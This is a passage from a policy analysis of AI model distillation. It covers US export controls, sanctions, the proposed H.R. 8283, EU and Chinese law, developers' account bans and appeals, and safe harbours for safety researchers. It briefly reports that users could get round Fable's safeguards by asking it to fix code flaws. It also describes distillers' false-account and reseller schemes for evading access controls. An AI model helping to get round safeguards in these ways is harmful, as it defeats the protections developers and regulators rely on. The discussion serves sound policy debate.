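The government has so far responded to distillation itself with warnings. In its April 2026 memorandum, NSTM-4, the White House promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, develop good practice and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with their host governments and sent a formal complaint to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought the promised steps reasonable but too weak, and noted that the memorandum didn't mention chip controls, with President Trump due to meet Xi Jinping soon afterwards.

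American officials threatened sanctions in July, the same month that Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Fable. By October 2026, the government had not sanctioned any laboratory or added one to the Entity List for distillation.

Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025 for a different reason. BIS said the company's AI research was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and wouldn't materially affect its business.

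Zhipu's record since then supports the second half of that reply. It has kept releasing strong open-weight models, and it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The listing by the US government made it harder for Zhipu to buy American items that other Chinese companies can still get freely. But the most advanced chips already needed a licence for any buyer in China, and the listing didn't cover chips that Zhipu rented abroad or models that it reached through an API. If Anthropic's account is right, Zhipu was running 273 Claude accounts about 17 months after it was listed, in breach of its contract with Anthropic.

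Zhipu's experience suggests that putting DeepSeek or Moonshot on the same list wouldn't do much by itself, though we can't tell from one company what Zhipu would have achieved without the listing.

### Contract and statute side by side

| | Usage terms | Export controls | Financial sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Customers who accepted them | Anyone handling a controlled item, in any country | Americans everywhere, and foreigners who involve them in a forbidden deal |
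| What triggers action | A breach, or suspicion of one | A controlled item, a forbidden use or a listed buyer | The Treasury names the target under a presidential order |
| Proof required | Reasonable belief for a ban; a provable claim in court | Reasonable cause, based on specific facts, for a listing | Reason to believe that the target fits the order |
| Speed | Minutes to weeks | Hours for a letter; months or years for a rule | Immediate once named, but building the case can take months |
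| Penalty | Lost account; possibly damages | Lost supplies; up to 20 years in prison for people who wilfully break the rules | Frozen property and lost services; the same maximum prison term |
| Appeal | The developer's own support team | A request to the committee; very limited court review | A request to the Treasury, then a US court |
| Reach | The developer's own service | US items and some foreign-made ones, worldwide | Property in American hands, dollar payments, American suppliers |
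| Cost to lawful users | Mistaken bans, identity checks | Paperwork, delays, sometimes a sudden loss of service | Customers of the target lose a supplier; banks refuse innocent customers to be safe |

The prison terms are for people who break the controls, such as a dealer who smuggles chips. The listed laboratory only loses its supplies, unless it takes part in the smuggling. Governments can therefore act against a company they could never bring to trial, but the company may keep going if it finds other suppliers.

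Challenges to government listings occasionally succeed. Xiaomi, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, went to court in 2021 after the Pentagon named it a Chinese military company. A judge blocked the designation that March, and the government dropped it in May. The list was neither the Entity List nor a Treasury blocking list, but the case shows that a Chinese company can get a hearing in Washington, while a Chinese customer whose Claude account Anthropic closes can appeal only to Anthropic.

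### Moonshot down both routes

Suppose Anthropic's account of Moonshot is accurate. Under its contract, Anthropic can close the 5,380 accounts that allegedly relayed requests without anyone's permission. It can also hide Claude's reasoning from any accounts that replace them. Moonshot would lose some money and training data, but it would keep the answers it has saved, its chips, its bank accounts and its Kimi models, none of which Anthropic can reach without a lawsuit.

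To take the government's route, Anthropic would first hand over its records. Officials would have to decide whether the records gave them reasonable cause, an easier test to meet than proving a breach of contract in court. If the committee then listed Moonshot, suppliers would need a licence to send it American items. The change would matter most for chips such as Nvidia's H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on these chips in January, allowing Chinese companies to get licences case by case. Moonshot would lose that option if its listing carried a presumption of refusal.

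Moonshot could try to buy through a new subsidiary. Just Security cites research showing that other listed Chinese companies set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. BIS wrote a rule that automatically extends listings to companies at least half owned by a listed one, but suspended it until November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

Just Security therefore proposes going further in stages. After the listing, a new presidential order would ban American cloud companies from renting computing power to Moonshot for AI training. It would also allow sanctions against the engineers who ran the campaign and the resellers who supplied the accounts. Moonshot would face full blocking only if it continued the campaign, and foreign cloud companies that helped it would then risk sanctions themselves.

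Full blocking sanctions would hurt Moonshot far more than any ban by Anthropic. American customers would have to stop paying for its API, and banks in other countries would probably avoid it rather than risk their dollar business. But people who had already downloaded its open-weight models would still have them. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and if a court decided that published model weights qualify, which it might, Americans could keep downloading them.

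Sanctions also wouldn't help Anthropic identify Moonshot's accounts, since a company that already uses false names would presumably keep using them. The Treasury can fine a business for serving a sanctioned customer even if the business didn't know, so Anthropic would have a strong reason to check everybody's identity more thoroughly. People with no connection to Moonshot, such as a translator in Nairobi, might then have to send in a passport.

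The US government has reason to hesitate before imposing export controls or sanctions, because China can respond by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and can't quickly get elsewhere. Just Security regards this as a more serious threat than retaliation against American AI companies, which sell little in China. Anthropic doesn't have to consider rare earth supplies before it closes an account.

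### How Europe and China reach foreign companies

The European Union makes compliance with its AI Act a condition of selling there. The Act, passed in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company must document the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. A foreign provider must also appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

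The Act might expose distillation, though it doesn't forbid it. In the Commission's template for the training-data summary, providers report whether they used data generated by other AI models, including through distillation, and which models on the market produced it. Moonshot would have to name Claude, leave it out and risk a fine, or stay out of Europe. No American developer's contract can oblige a rival to publish that information. However, the Act gives the Commission little power over a laboratory that doesn't want European customers, and a Claude user who only trains a model for use inside China has no obligations to the Commission.

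China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals from carrying out, or helping to carry out, another country's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and companies. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop it. The government can also freeze the property in China of people and organisations involved in making or applying such measures, and ban them from doing business there.

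Suppose the United States sanctions Moonshot, a Chinese AI company. A cloud company in Singapore with customers in both countries then risks sanctions from the US Treasury if it keeps Moonshot's contract, and a lawsuit from Moonshot in Beijing if it cancels. A company that has to choose will probably obey whichever government can do it more harm.

Anthropic is less exposed, partly because it has little in China to seize. It can also argue that its ban on Chinese-owned customers is its own commercial policy and does not carry out any government's sanctions. That argument would be weaker if Congress penalized breaking Anthropic's terms. Amazon and Google, which sell Claude through their clouds and do other business with Chinese companies, would be more exposed.

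### Why each depends on the other

Supporters of chip controls worry that distillation could let a laboratory obtain through an API what it lacks the chips to develop. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. That advantage is worth much less if American developers use it to create new abilities and Chinese laboratories can copy them for the price of some accounts.

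DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens. The highest estimate for the text in all 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February was 400 billion tokens. At DeepSeek's rate, training a model like V3 on all of that text would take roughly 72,000 chip-hours, or about four days on a cluster of 760 chips, the limit under the November rule. The same cluster would need nearly five months for V3's original training on 14.8 trillion tokens.

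So the limit could seriously slow a laboratory that trains a large model from scratch, but would barely affect one that trains an existing model on distilled answers. For the second laboratory, the developer's defences are the only real obstacle. But the calculation leaves out reinforcement learning, which can take a great deal of computing power, and newer models are larger than V3. A laboratory also needs chips to run the model for its customers. Uren notes that DeepSeek's V4 was badly delayed after the company failed to train it on Huawei's chips, so access to answers from American models evidently didn't make up for a lack of American hardware.

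The developers also need the chip controls. Their defences against distillation delay other laboratories, but one with plenty of chips can use that time to generate its own training data and catch up without distilling the developers' models. How much the developers' defences and the chip controls depend on each other is uncertain, because it is unproven how much distillation contributes to a laboratory's progress. If it helps only modestly, chip controls would remain mostly effective even if every developer's defences failed.

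Neither instrument covers copying from the open-weight models that laboratories now use as teachers. A Chinese company needs no account with an American developer to train on such a model's answers, and if it rents 700 H100s in a data centre with no other Chinese customers, it stays below the threshold of the November rule.

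## Should breaking a company's terms trigger government penalties?

A laboratory that breaks Anthropic's terms currently risks losing its accounts and perhaps being sued, while export controls and sanctions follow separate rules. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would connect the two systems. Under the bill, a foreign company that trained its model on Claude's answers in breach of contract could be named on a public list of attackers, be added to the Entity List, or have its American property frozen.

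The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Bill Huizenga introduced it in April with John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report on a draft, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as possible targets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 22 April by 43 votes to 0, according to U.S. House of Representatives records. The bill was part of a package of export control bills, according to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*.

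In June Huizenga tried to attach the text to the annual defence bill, which the House passed in July, according to *House passes FY27 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) from Speaker Johnson's office. But Huizenga's entry in the list of amendments in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* concerns sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, so the AI text apparently never reached a vote of the full House. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging in mid-November that Congress pass the AI bill. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors may have to start again.

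### What counts as an attack

The bill's central term is "model extraction attack". It means extracting a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model, in a way that meets at least one of three conditions:

- The user gets round an access control, an identity check or a geographic restriction.
- The user relies on fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
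- The user breaks a term that specifically forbids training other models on the outputs.

A customer can meet the third condition without deceiving anyone, for example by signing up under a real name, paying every invoice and then training a model the terms forbid. The first condition also depends partly on the contract, because it covers "contractual" access controls, and a developer can create a geographic restriction by writing one into its terms. Deleting the third condition would therefore still leave some of the developers' private rules in the law.

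The definition excludes training that complies with the terms, that the owner has expressly authorised, or that falls within a "permitted exception", a phrase OpenAI's business contract also uses. The model's owner must be American, so a French or Chinese developer gets no protection. The bill also excludes open-weight models, so Moonshot would not commit an attack by training on the open-weight OpenAI model that the September advisory listed among its sources.

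Officials could infer the purpose of the requests from the circumstances. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists the volume and timing of requests, a focus on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and activity that matches another model's development schedule. Developers' detectors look for much the same signs, but innocent customers can show them too. A software company that tests four American models from ten accounts shortly before launching its own small model would probably show all of them. Officials would still need to establish one of the three conditions, but if the company's contract bans training on outputs, an inference about purpose would largely establish the third.

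### From a finding to a penalty

The government would have 180 days after enactment to determine which "entities of concern" had carried out attacks or sold access through account networks. In the April text, the State Department leads this assessment and maintains the public list. The June version from the U.S. House of Representatives gives both jobs to the Commerce Department but keeps the three conditions.

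The public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would name people and companies found to have conducted or directed attacks in the past year. It could stay online for up to five years.

The bill would require the committee that runs the Entity List to vote within 210 days on whether to add the attackers, their account suppliers, and affiliates at least 50 per cent owned. The committee can already list such companies, so the bill adds a duty to decide. The drafting is odd because the vote covers only attacks that happen after the assessment is complete. If the assessment took its full 180 days, the committee would have 30 days of conduct to consider before its deadline. None of the campaigns reported in 2026 would count, though the committee could still act on them under its existing powers.

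The President could also choose to freeze the property of entities of concern, including for earlier attacks. Distillation itself would not become a crime, since the prison terms would apply only to people who break the sanctions.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost $35 million up to 2031. That would pay for the equivalent of five full-time employees to run the systems for sharing threat information and prepare the reports. The office expects the bill to affect "very few additional people and entities".

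### Four cases

The definitions cover more than that forecast suggests. Critics have proposed a narrower test that requires both account fraud and systematic extraction, and the last column of this table applies it.

| Case | Rule that applies | Entity of concern? | Covered by the narrower test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory with 5,000 false accounts | All three conditions | Yes, by location | Yes |
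| Proxy reseller in Shenzhen | Separate rule on account sellers | Yes, by location | Only if it takes part in extraction |
| Student in Shanghai who trains on 500 answers | Probably all three conditions | Yes, by location | No |
| French start-up that breaks a no-competition clause | Third condition | Yes, by conduct | No |

The sponsors had the laboratory's case in mind, and the bill easily covers it. It is less clear whether the bill covers a laboratory that buys saved conversations from a reseller, as SenseTime allegedly did. All three conditions describe "querying", and a buyer of old transcripts hasn't queried anything. The bill may therefore miss a kind of distillation that contracts can't reach either.

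Resellers come under a rule on "fraudulent account network providers". These are foreign entities that knowingly and intentionally provide accounts giving entities of concern access to models that a location restriction would otherwise block. Despite its name, the definition doesn't require fraud, and the buyers don't have to be training models. Anyone located in China is an entity of concern, so the rule covers a Shenzhen reseller whose customers only want help with homework. The rule exempts services that only disguise a user's location for the sake of free expression, which should protect ordinary VPNs.

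A Vietnamese-owned reseller in Hanoi would be harder to reach. The initial assessment covers only sellers that are themselves entities of concern, which this one would be only if it took orders from China or distilled models itself. Later assessments could lead to a vote on adding it to the Entity List, but the power to freeze property is limited to entities of concern. A reseller that owns no advanced chips and buys no American equipment wouldn't lose much by being listed.

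Suppose the student in Shanghai buys access to Claude from a reseller, saves 500 answers and trains a small model on them for a university course. The student has got around a geographic restriction, used somebody else's account and broken Anthropic's ban on training "an AI model". The bill sets no minimum size for an attack. Arguably, 500 answers don't extract a model's "capabilities", and a sensible official would probably agree. If the official disagreed, the student could be on a US government list of attackers while looking for a first job.

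The French case is the most troubling for the bill's drafting. Suppose a start-up in Lyon opens an OpenAI account in its own name, has the model score answers written by its own chatbot, which competes with ChatGPT, and uses those scores in training. This breaks OpenAI's November 2026 policy and so meets the third condition. France isn't a "country of concern", a category that covers China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes if the government designates them. But the bill's third definition of an entity of concern covers any foreign person conducting a model extraction attack, wherever they are. The June version keeps this definition.

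Officials would probably leave the Lyon start-up alone, since the bill's stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries. But they could still freeze its American property for breaking a promise that a US court might refuse to enforce as a contract. A start-up in Ohio could do the same thing without risk under the bill, because only foreigners can be entities of concern. So could xAI, which has distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Elon Musk's testimony.

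The bank in Nairobi that trains a small program to sort customer complaints has a similar problem. Anthropic's two bans on training don't match, and under H.R. 8283 that difference could determine whether the bank counts as having attacked an American model.

### The case for penalties

The developers' own sanctions are weak. IAPS argues that detection without credible enforcement is unlikely to change a distiller's incentives, since the Chinese companies presumably knew they were breaking the terms. It also describes a coordination problem. Proxy resellers earn more when they sell more access, and no single developer can shut down their market. A government that can threaten a reseller's bank or a laboratory's suppliers has more leverage.

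IAPS also gives a military reason for acting. It cites an analysis of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, which found that the armed forces were seeking to use AI, including DeepSeek's models. If copied abilities end up in weapons or intelligence work, the government has a reason to act against distillation beyond protecting developers' profits. IAPS accepts that people disagree about how much distillation helps, but thinks the potential harm justifies a precautionary response.

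FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed the bill in June mainly because it would close a loophole in chip controls. Huizenga makes a broader claim in WIRX's *Huizenga legislation seeks to prevent theft of AI technology from US firms*, calling distillation "the new frontier of Chinese economic coercion". The bill's opening section lists model weights and architectures among the things attackers acquire. Distillers obtain neither, so the bill's findings poorly describe the cases behind it, though distillation can still do harm.

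Hansen argues that the bill would give the United States time to develop its models safely, but the bill doesn't require American developers to use the time that way. Hansen also describes distillation as something an AI company does "using false accounts". If the bill covered only distillation done through false accounts, many of the objections to it would disappear.

Whether the penalties would deter anyone depends on whether officials used them. Zhipu's experience suggests that a listing alone isn't enough of a deterrent, and officials have been slow to use even that power. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes two months of speculation about listings over distillation that had produced none by mid-October. A compulsory vote would at least make the decision harder to put off. The public list might be a stronger deterrent, especially for a company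 like MiniMax that has to reassure foreign customers.

### The case against borrowing the terms

The most detailed criticism comes from a supporter of the bill. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado points out that terms of service differ between companies, change often, and forbid plenty of conduct that poses little or no security risk.

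If H.R. 8283 had been in force when OpenAI updated its policy in November 2026, the new ban on training with a model's scores and rankings would have immediately widened the range of conduct open to federal sanctions, without a vote in Congress or a public consultation. OpenAI could have narrowed that range again the following month. The bill doesn't specify which version of the terms applies if they change during a training project.

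The power to authorise training would also give a developer considerable influence over its rivals. Suppose an American developer finds that two foreign companies have trained on its model's answers. It could offer the first a licence and report the second to the US Commerce Department. Officials would make the final decision, but the developer would have chosen which competitor to accuse.

Maldonado's second concern is the evidence behind the government's public list, which would probably be based on what AI companies disclosed, without independent verification. The text sets no standard of proof for the list and no procedure for getting off it. It also forbids officials to publish a developer's confidential information without permission, so a listed company might not learn why it was listed. In the September advisory, the agencies said DeepSeek had distilled models that didn't exist at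 the time. A company could lose its customers if an official designation contained an error like that.

Penalties also carry a diplomatic risk. Martindale reports that in September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. That risk is a reason to save penalties for serious cases with good evidence, but it isn't a decisive objection, since Beijing could make the same threat against any effective measure.

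### Laws that already depend on private rules

Supporters can fairly reply that the law often depends on private permission. Crossing a field may be lawful or a trespass, depending on what the farmer allows. Trade secret law protects a recipe partly because the company made its cooks sign confidentiality agreements. So it can't be wrong in principle for a statute to refer to a company's terms.

Under some AI laws, breaking a company's terms can already lead to government enforcement. Under California's AI Transparency Act, a business that loses its licence for disabling the marking of AI-generated output must stop using the system, and government lawyers can ask a court to make it stop. But California's legislature decided what the licence term had to achieve and when the developer had to act, so a developer can't expand the law by rewriting its licence.

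The European Union's AI Act uses private terms mainly as information. A provider of a general-purpose model must include its acceptable use policy in the documentation it keeps for regulators and in the information it gives companies that build on the model, but the Act doesn't make every breach of that policy an offence. Its rules for high-risk systems are closer to H.R. 8283. A business that uses such a system, for example to screen job applicants, must follow the provider's instructions, and once the rules apply, regulators can fine it for not doing so. However, the Act lists what the instructions must contain, such as the system's accuracy and known risks, and the list doesn't include a ban on building competing products.

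In both laws, the legislature chose the public purpose and required companies to write terms or instructions to serve it. Under the third condition in H.R. 8283, by contrast, developers decide what to forbid and the government attaches the penalty. Congress has previously been warier of this. Its 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information excludes conduct that only violates a consumer's terms of service. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court also rejected a reading of the main hacking statute that would have criminalised ordinary breaches of website terms.

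### Punishing the fraud

Maldonado proposes four amendments:

1. Define the forbidden conduct as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities.
2. Publish a summary of the evidence for each company on the list, while protecting classified sources.
3. Add explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.
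4. Explain how the US government's own AI development fits the new rules.

The fourth concerns the Pentagon, whose 2026 AI strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. Maldonado cites research in which commercial models refused up to 98 per cent of operationally relevant military queries. Defence officials therefore have a reason to train models to get around developers' restrictions while Washington punishes foreigners for ignoring them. Maldonado considers training on properly licensed models entirely different from fraud, but wants Congress to write the distinction into the bill.

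The first amendment would make the biggest difference. The bill would still cover the laboratory with 5,000 false accounts, but not the French start-up and the Nairobi bank, which used their own names, or the student, whose 500 answers hardly amount to a systematic effort. The amendment would also make the bill easier to defend abroad. Maldonado wants the United States to agree common rules with allies including France, and the French government would be a more willing partner if the law didn't apply to honest customers in Lyon.

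A simpler alternative is to punish industrial-scale fraud and leave distillation out of the definition, as Fedasiuk suggests. Investigators would then only have to prove the use of false identities or stolen cards, and could skip the difficult question of what anyone did with the answers. This approach would also catch resellers whose customers never distil. Its main weakness is that, without a firm threshold for "industrial", the law could apply to any programmer in Shanghai who signs up with a borrowed phone number to debug code.

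Either version would let some large-scale distillers escape penalties. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group could open an account honestly and train a rival model on millions of answers without committing fraud. That gap seems acceptable, because contracts work best when the developer knows who the customer is, can close the account and has somebody to sue. Public penalties add most against false accounts, where contracts fail.

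The safe harbour for academic research would need careful limits. Fraudsters have often exploited Anthropic's programmes for education and security research, and a laboratory that can create 5,000 fake customers can presumably fake academic credentials too.

IAPS suggests using an existing law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. The Act requires the President to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or economic stability. It also covers those who give the thieves significant support, which could include resellers. The government first used it in February 2026. A developer's terms would not define the offence, but the government would have to treat a model's capabilities as a trade secret, which IAPS admits would be a novel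 interpretation.

### Guidance and shared defences

Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would impose no penalties. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed it in October 2026. Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill defines an entity of concern as an organisation based in one of those four countries or acting under the direction of a company there. NIST's director could add others by name, but the Lyon start-up would otherwise be outside the bill.

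Harrigan told Johnson that rivals could stay six to twelve months behind the United States for 5 to 10 per cent of the spending, then overtake it if American investment faltered. This politician's estimate is more precise than the evidence on distillation's contribution supports. More usefully, the bill would require NIST to first define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing around open models. Congress could then base penalties on that definition instead of each developer's terms.

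Voluntary standards won't deter a laboratory that already uses stolen cards, but they could help companies that don't know what to look for. IAPS, which also wants a NIST framework, thinks smaller model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators would benefit most, because they lack the largest developers' expertise and have weaknesses that distillers can exploit.

The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee combines both approaches. Its recommendations on penalties, headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction", take up about a page, while those on sharing threat information and strengthening defences take up about five. The committees also want American companies to find out which Chinese models they are running, and the United States to build a competitive open-weight model. This last recommendation responds to their finding that American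 businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American ones. A sanction on Moonshot wouldn't by itself give those businesses an American model at the same price.

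## What protects users abroad from arbitrary enforcement?

A foreign company on the bill's public list of attackers would have no set procedure for getting removed. If a developer closes a customer's account by mistake, the customer can contest the closure, but through a procedure the developer runs.

### Notice, reasons and appeals

Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* gives three examples of grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaking its terms of service. To appeal, the user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form. Anthropic says it will reply as soon as it can but sets no deadline. People on its individual plans can still export their data after a ban for violating the usage policy, so a translator in Nairobi with such a plan could still retrieve her saved work.

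OpenAI also handles appeals itself, through its support team. The May 2024 version of Google's general terms promises more. Where reasonably possible, Google says it will give advance notice, explain its reasons and let the user fix the problem, unless this would cause harm or compromise an investigation.

Of the three companies, only Anthropic seems to publish regular totals of bans, appeals and reversals. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the last column of this table is calculated from them.

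| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. It may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them.

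Anthropic's totals don't give an error rate, because only about 3.5 per cent of banned accounts appealed. If the only mistakes were the bans overturned on appeal, Anthropic wrongly banned 42,000 accounts. If the accounts that didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those that did, the total is about 1.2 million. The lower figure is probably closer, since a reseller with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal for each one. But some innocent users don't appeal either, and Anthropic may reject good appeals. Anthropic also doesn't break the totals down by country or reason, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a customer in Lagos is more likely to lose an account by mistake than one in London.

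### When a business loses its model

Few of the users who won those reversals have published accounts that others can check. A post on DEV Community, *Anthropic Bans Can Hit Teams, APIs, and Billing Separately*, cites reports of a whole company losing Claude at once and suggests that access, appeals and billing may not stay aligned then. No AI Lockout, a campaign by locked-out users, complains that a public post can sometimes get a company's attention when the company's appeal form doesn't. Both sources are weak evidence of how often these problems occur. If the campaign is right, though, customers who have few followers or don't write in English are at a disadvantage.

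A business can also lose access to a model without breaking any rule. Windsurf, an American coding tool, offered its users Claude among other models. In June 2025, its chief executive said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. This followed reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf had to look for capacity from other suppliers and ask some users to bring their own API keys.

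The largest known loss of access was the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners. Anthropic described Fable as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the government hadn't accused those customers of anything. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be that users could get around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models could do the same.

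Anthropic's older models stayed online, so a business that could switch to one of them lost quality but not its whole service. A second American supplier would protect a firm in Nairobi against a mistake by Anthropic, but not against an order from Washington that covered both suppliers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check the nationality of AI users.

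### What consumer law adds

European consumers have rights beyond those in the contract. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless it has serious grounds. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains a similar test and list. Strong evidence of hacking would presumably count as serious grounds, but a suspicion that the developer refuses to explain might not.

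No court seems to have applied these rules to a ban by an AI developer, but a Dutch case about the social network X is similar. X had made the account of Danny Mekić, a paying user, harder for others to find. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that a term letting X restrict access as it liked was unfair, so X couldn't rely on it. In a parallel case, the court found that X had also broken the EU's data protection rules on decisions made solely by software. A consumer banned by a classifier without human review could try the same two arguments.

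*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, the 2026 study of 86 tools, indicates how often such rules might matter. Newman and Sawicki, two American law professors, started with a venture capital firm's ranking of the 50 most visited AI websites and a law firm's list of products its clients were following. Their assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each set, and the professors resolved disagreements. The table compares some of their findings with an EU consumer's legal position, assuming the developer directs its business at the consumer's country.

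| Term | Share of the 86 tools | Position of an EU consumer |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes go to arbitration | 54.7% | Suspect, so a court may disregard it |
| Disputes go to a named place | 81.4% | Can still sue at home |
| A named law applies | 91.9% | Keeps the mandatory protections of home law |
| One side can change the terms without the other's consent | 96.5% | Suspect unless the contract states a valid reason |
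| No claims for negligence | 84.9% | Suspect, above all for death or injury |

Only two of the 86 tools had terms governed by the law of the user's own country. Arbitration clauses were less common than in an earlier survey of other online contracts, where 66 per cent had them, and many of the AI tools' clauses still allowed small claims in court. But the terms of 75 tools required users to compensate the provider for certain claims, and only two tools had terms that required the provider to compensate users if an output infringed someone's copyright.

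The study didn't record account-closure terms, so it can't show how many providers may ban a user without giving a reason. It does suggest why a consumer might never challenge such a term. Newman and Sawicki point out that even unenforceable terms deter people from making a claim, and they want lawmakers to void some one-sided terms and penalise companies that overuse them.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users stronger procedural rights, but only on the services it covers. A company that hosts users' content must give specific reasons when it suspends an account over that content. Online platforms, except small ones, must also handle complaints free of charge and cooperate with independent dispute bodies. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of Claude.ai. For example, it describes how the company and its search provider block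 illegal web pages. If the Act applies only to those features, someone whom Anthropic bans over an ordinary private chat may have no right under it to an independent review.

### Weaker rules for businesses

A freelance translator in Lyon who uses Claude for paid work isn't a consumer under the directive, so she doesn't get most of this protection. Some national laws protect businesses too. German courts can review standard terms between companies, and French law can make a company pay for ending an established business relationship without proper written notice. But Anthropic's European business contracts choose Irish law, so the translator would first have to persuade a court that the French rule applied.

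The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 lets courts reject unreasonable exclusions of liability in standard business terms, but it generally doesn't protect British firms whose contracts are governed by Irish law. A software firm in Nairobi has a contract under California law that disclaims Anthropic's liability for losses from a suspension. Even if the firm proved that the suspension was a mistake, it might recover nothing for the customers it lost while suspended.

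### Researchers who test the models

Safety researchers are unusually likely to look like violators, because testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack may mean asking it to. In early 2024 the artist Reid Southen tested whether Midjourney, an image generator, would reproduce scenes from well-known films. It did, and Midjourney suspended several of his accounts.

That March, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who tested in good faith and disclosed problems responsibly (the legal protection), and not to ban them (the technical protection). An independent body such as a university could help decide who qualified for the technical protection. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in support.

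The second protection matters more in practice, since a promise not to sue wouldn't have restored Southen's accounts. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused researchers' request for an exemption from the law on breaking digital locks, largely because the obstacles they described came from the companies' control of accounts rather than from that law.

Developers have since adopted parts of the proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to find ways around their safeguards, usually through programmes that require an application or an invitation. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, developers commit not to take legal or technical action in retaliation against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. This commitment covers evaluators who are given access by the developers to study the most serious risks.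 It doesn't clearly cover a doctoral student in Accra who tests a chatbot in Twi on an ordinary account without asking permission. She may well find problems that an American team would miss, but she has to rely on the developer's goodwill.

### Who decides which countries get the technology?

Appeals and consumer law protect only people who were already customers, so they don't help a start-up in Bangui, whose country isn't on Anthropic's list of supported countries. The political objection to such exclusions is that a handful of American companies, under pressure from one government, decide which countries can use a technology that is becoming as general-purpose as electricity or the internet.

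The developers can answer that no company has to sell everywhere, that they must obey American law, and that some governments could force local firms to misuse a model or hand over data. This is a serious argument for restrictions on China, but it doesn't obviously explain why the Central African Republic is left out. When the American government shut foreigners out of Fable, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic isn't a government, and customers can go elsewhere, but it offers no process to the countries it leaves out.

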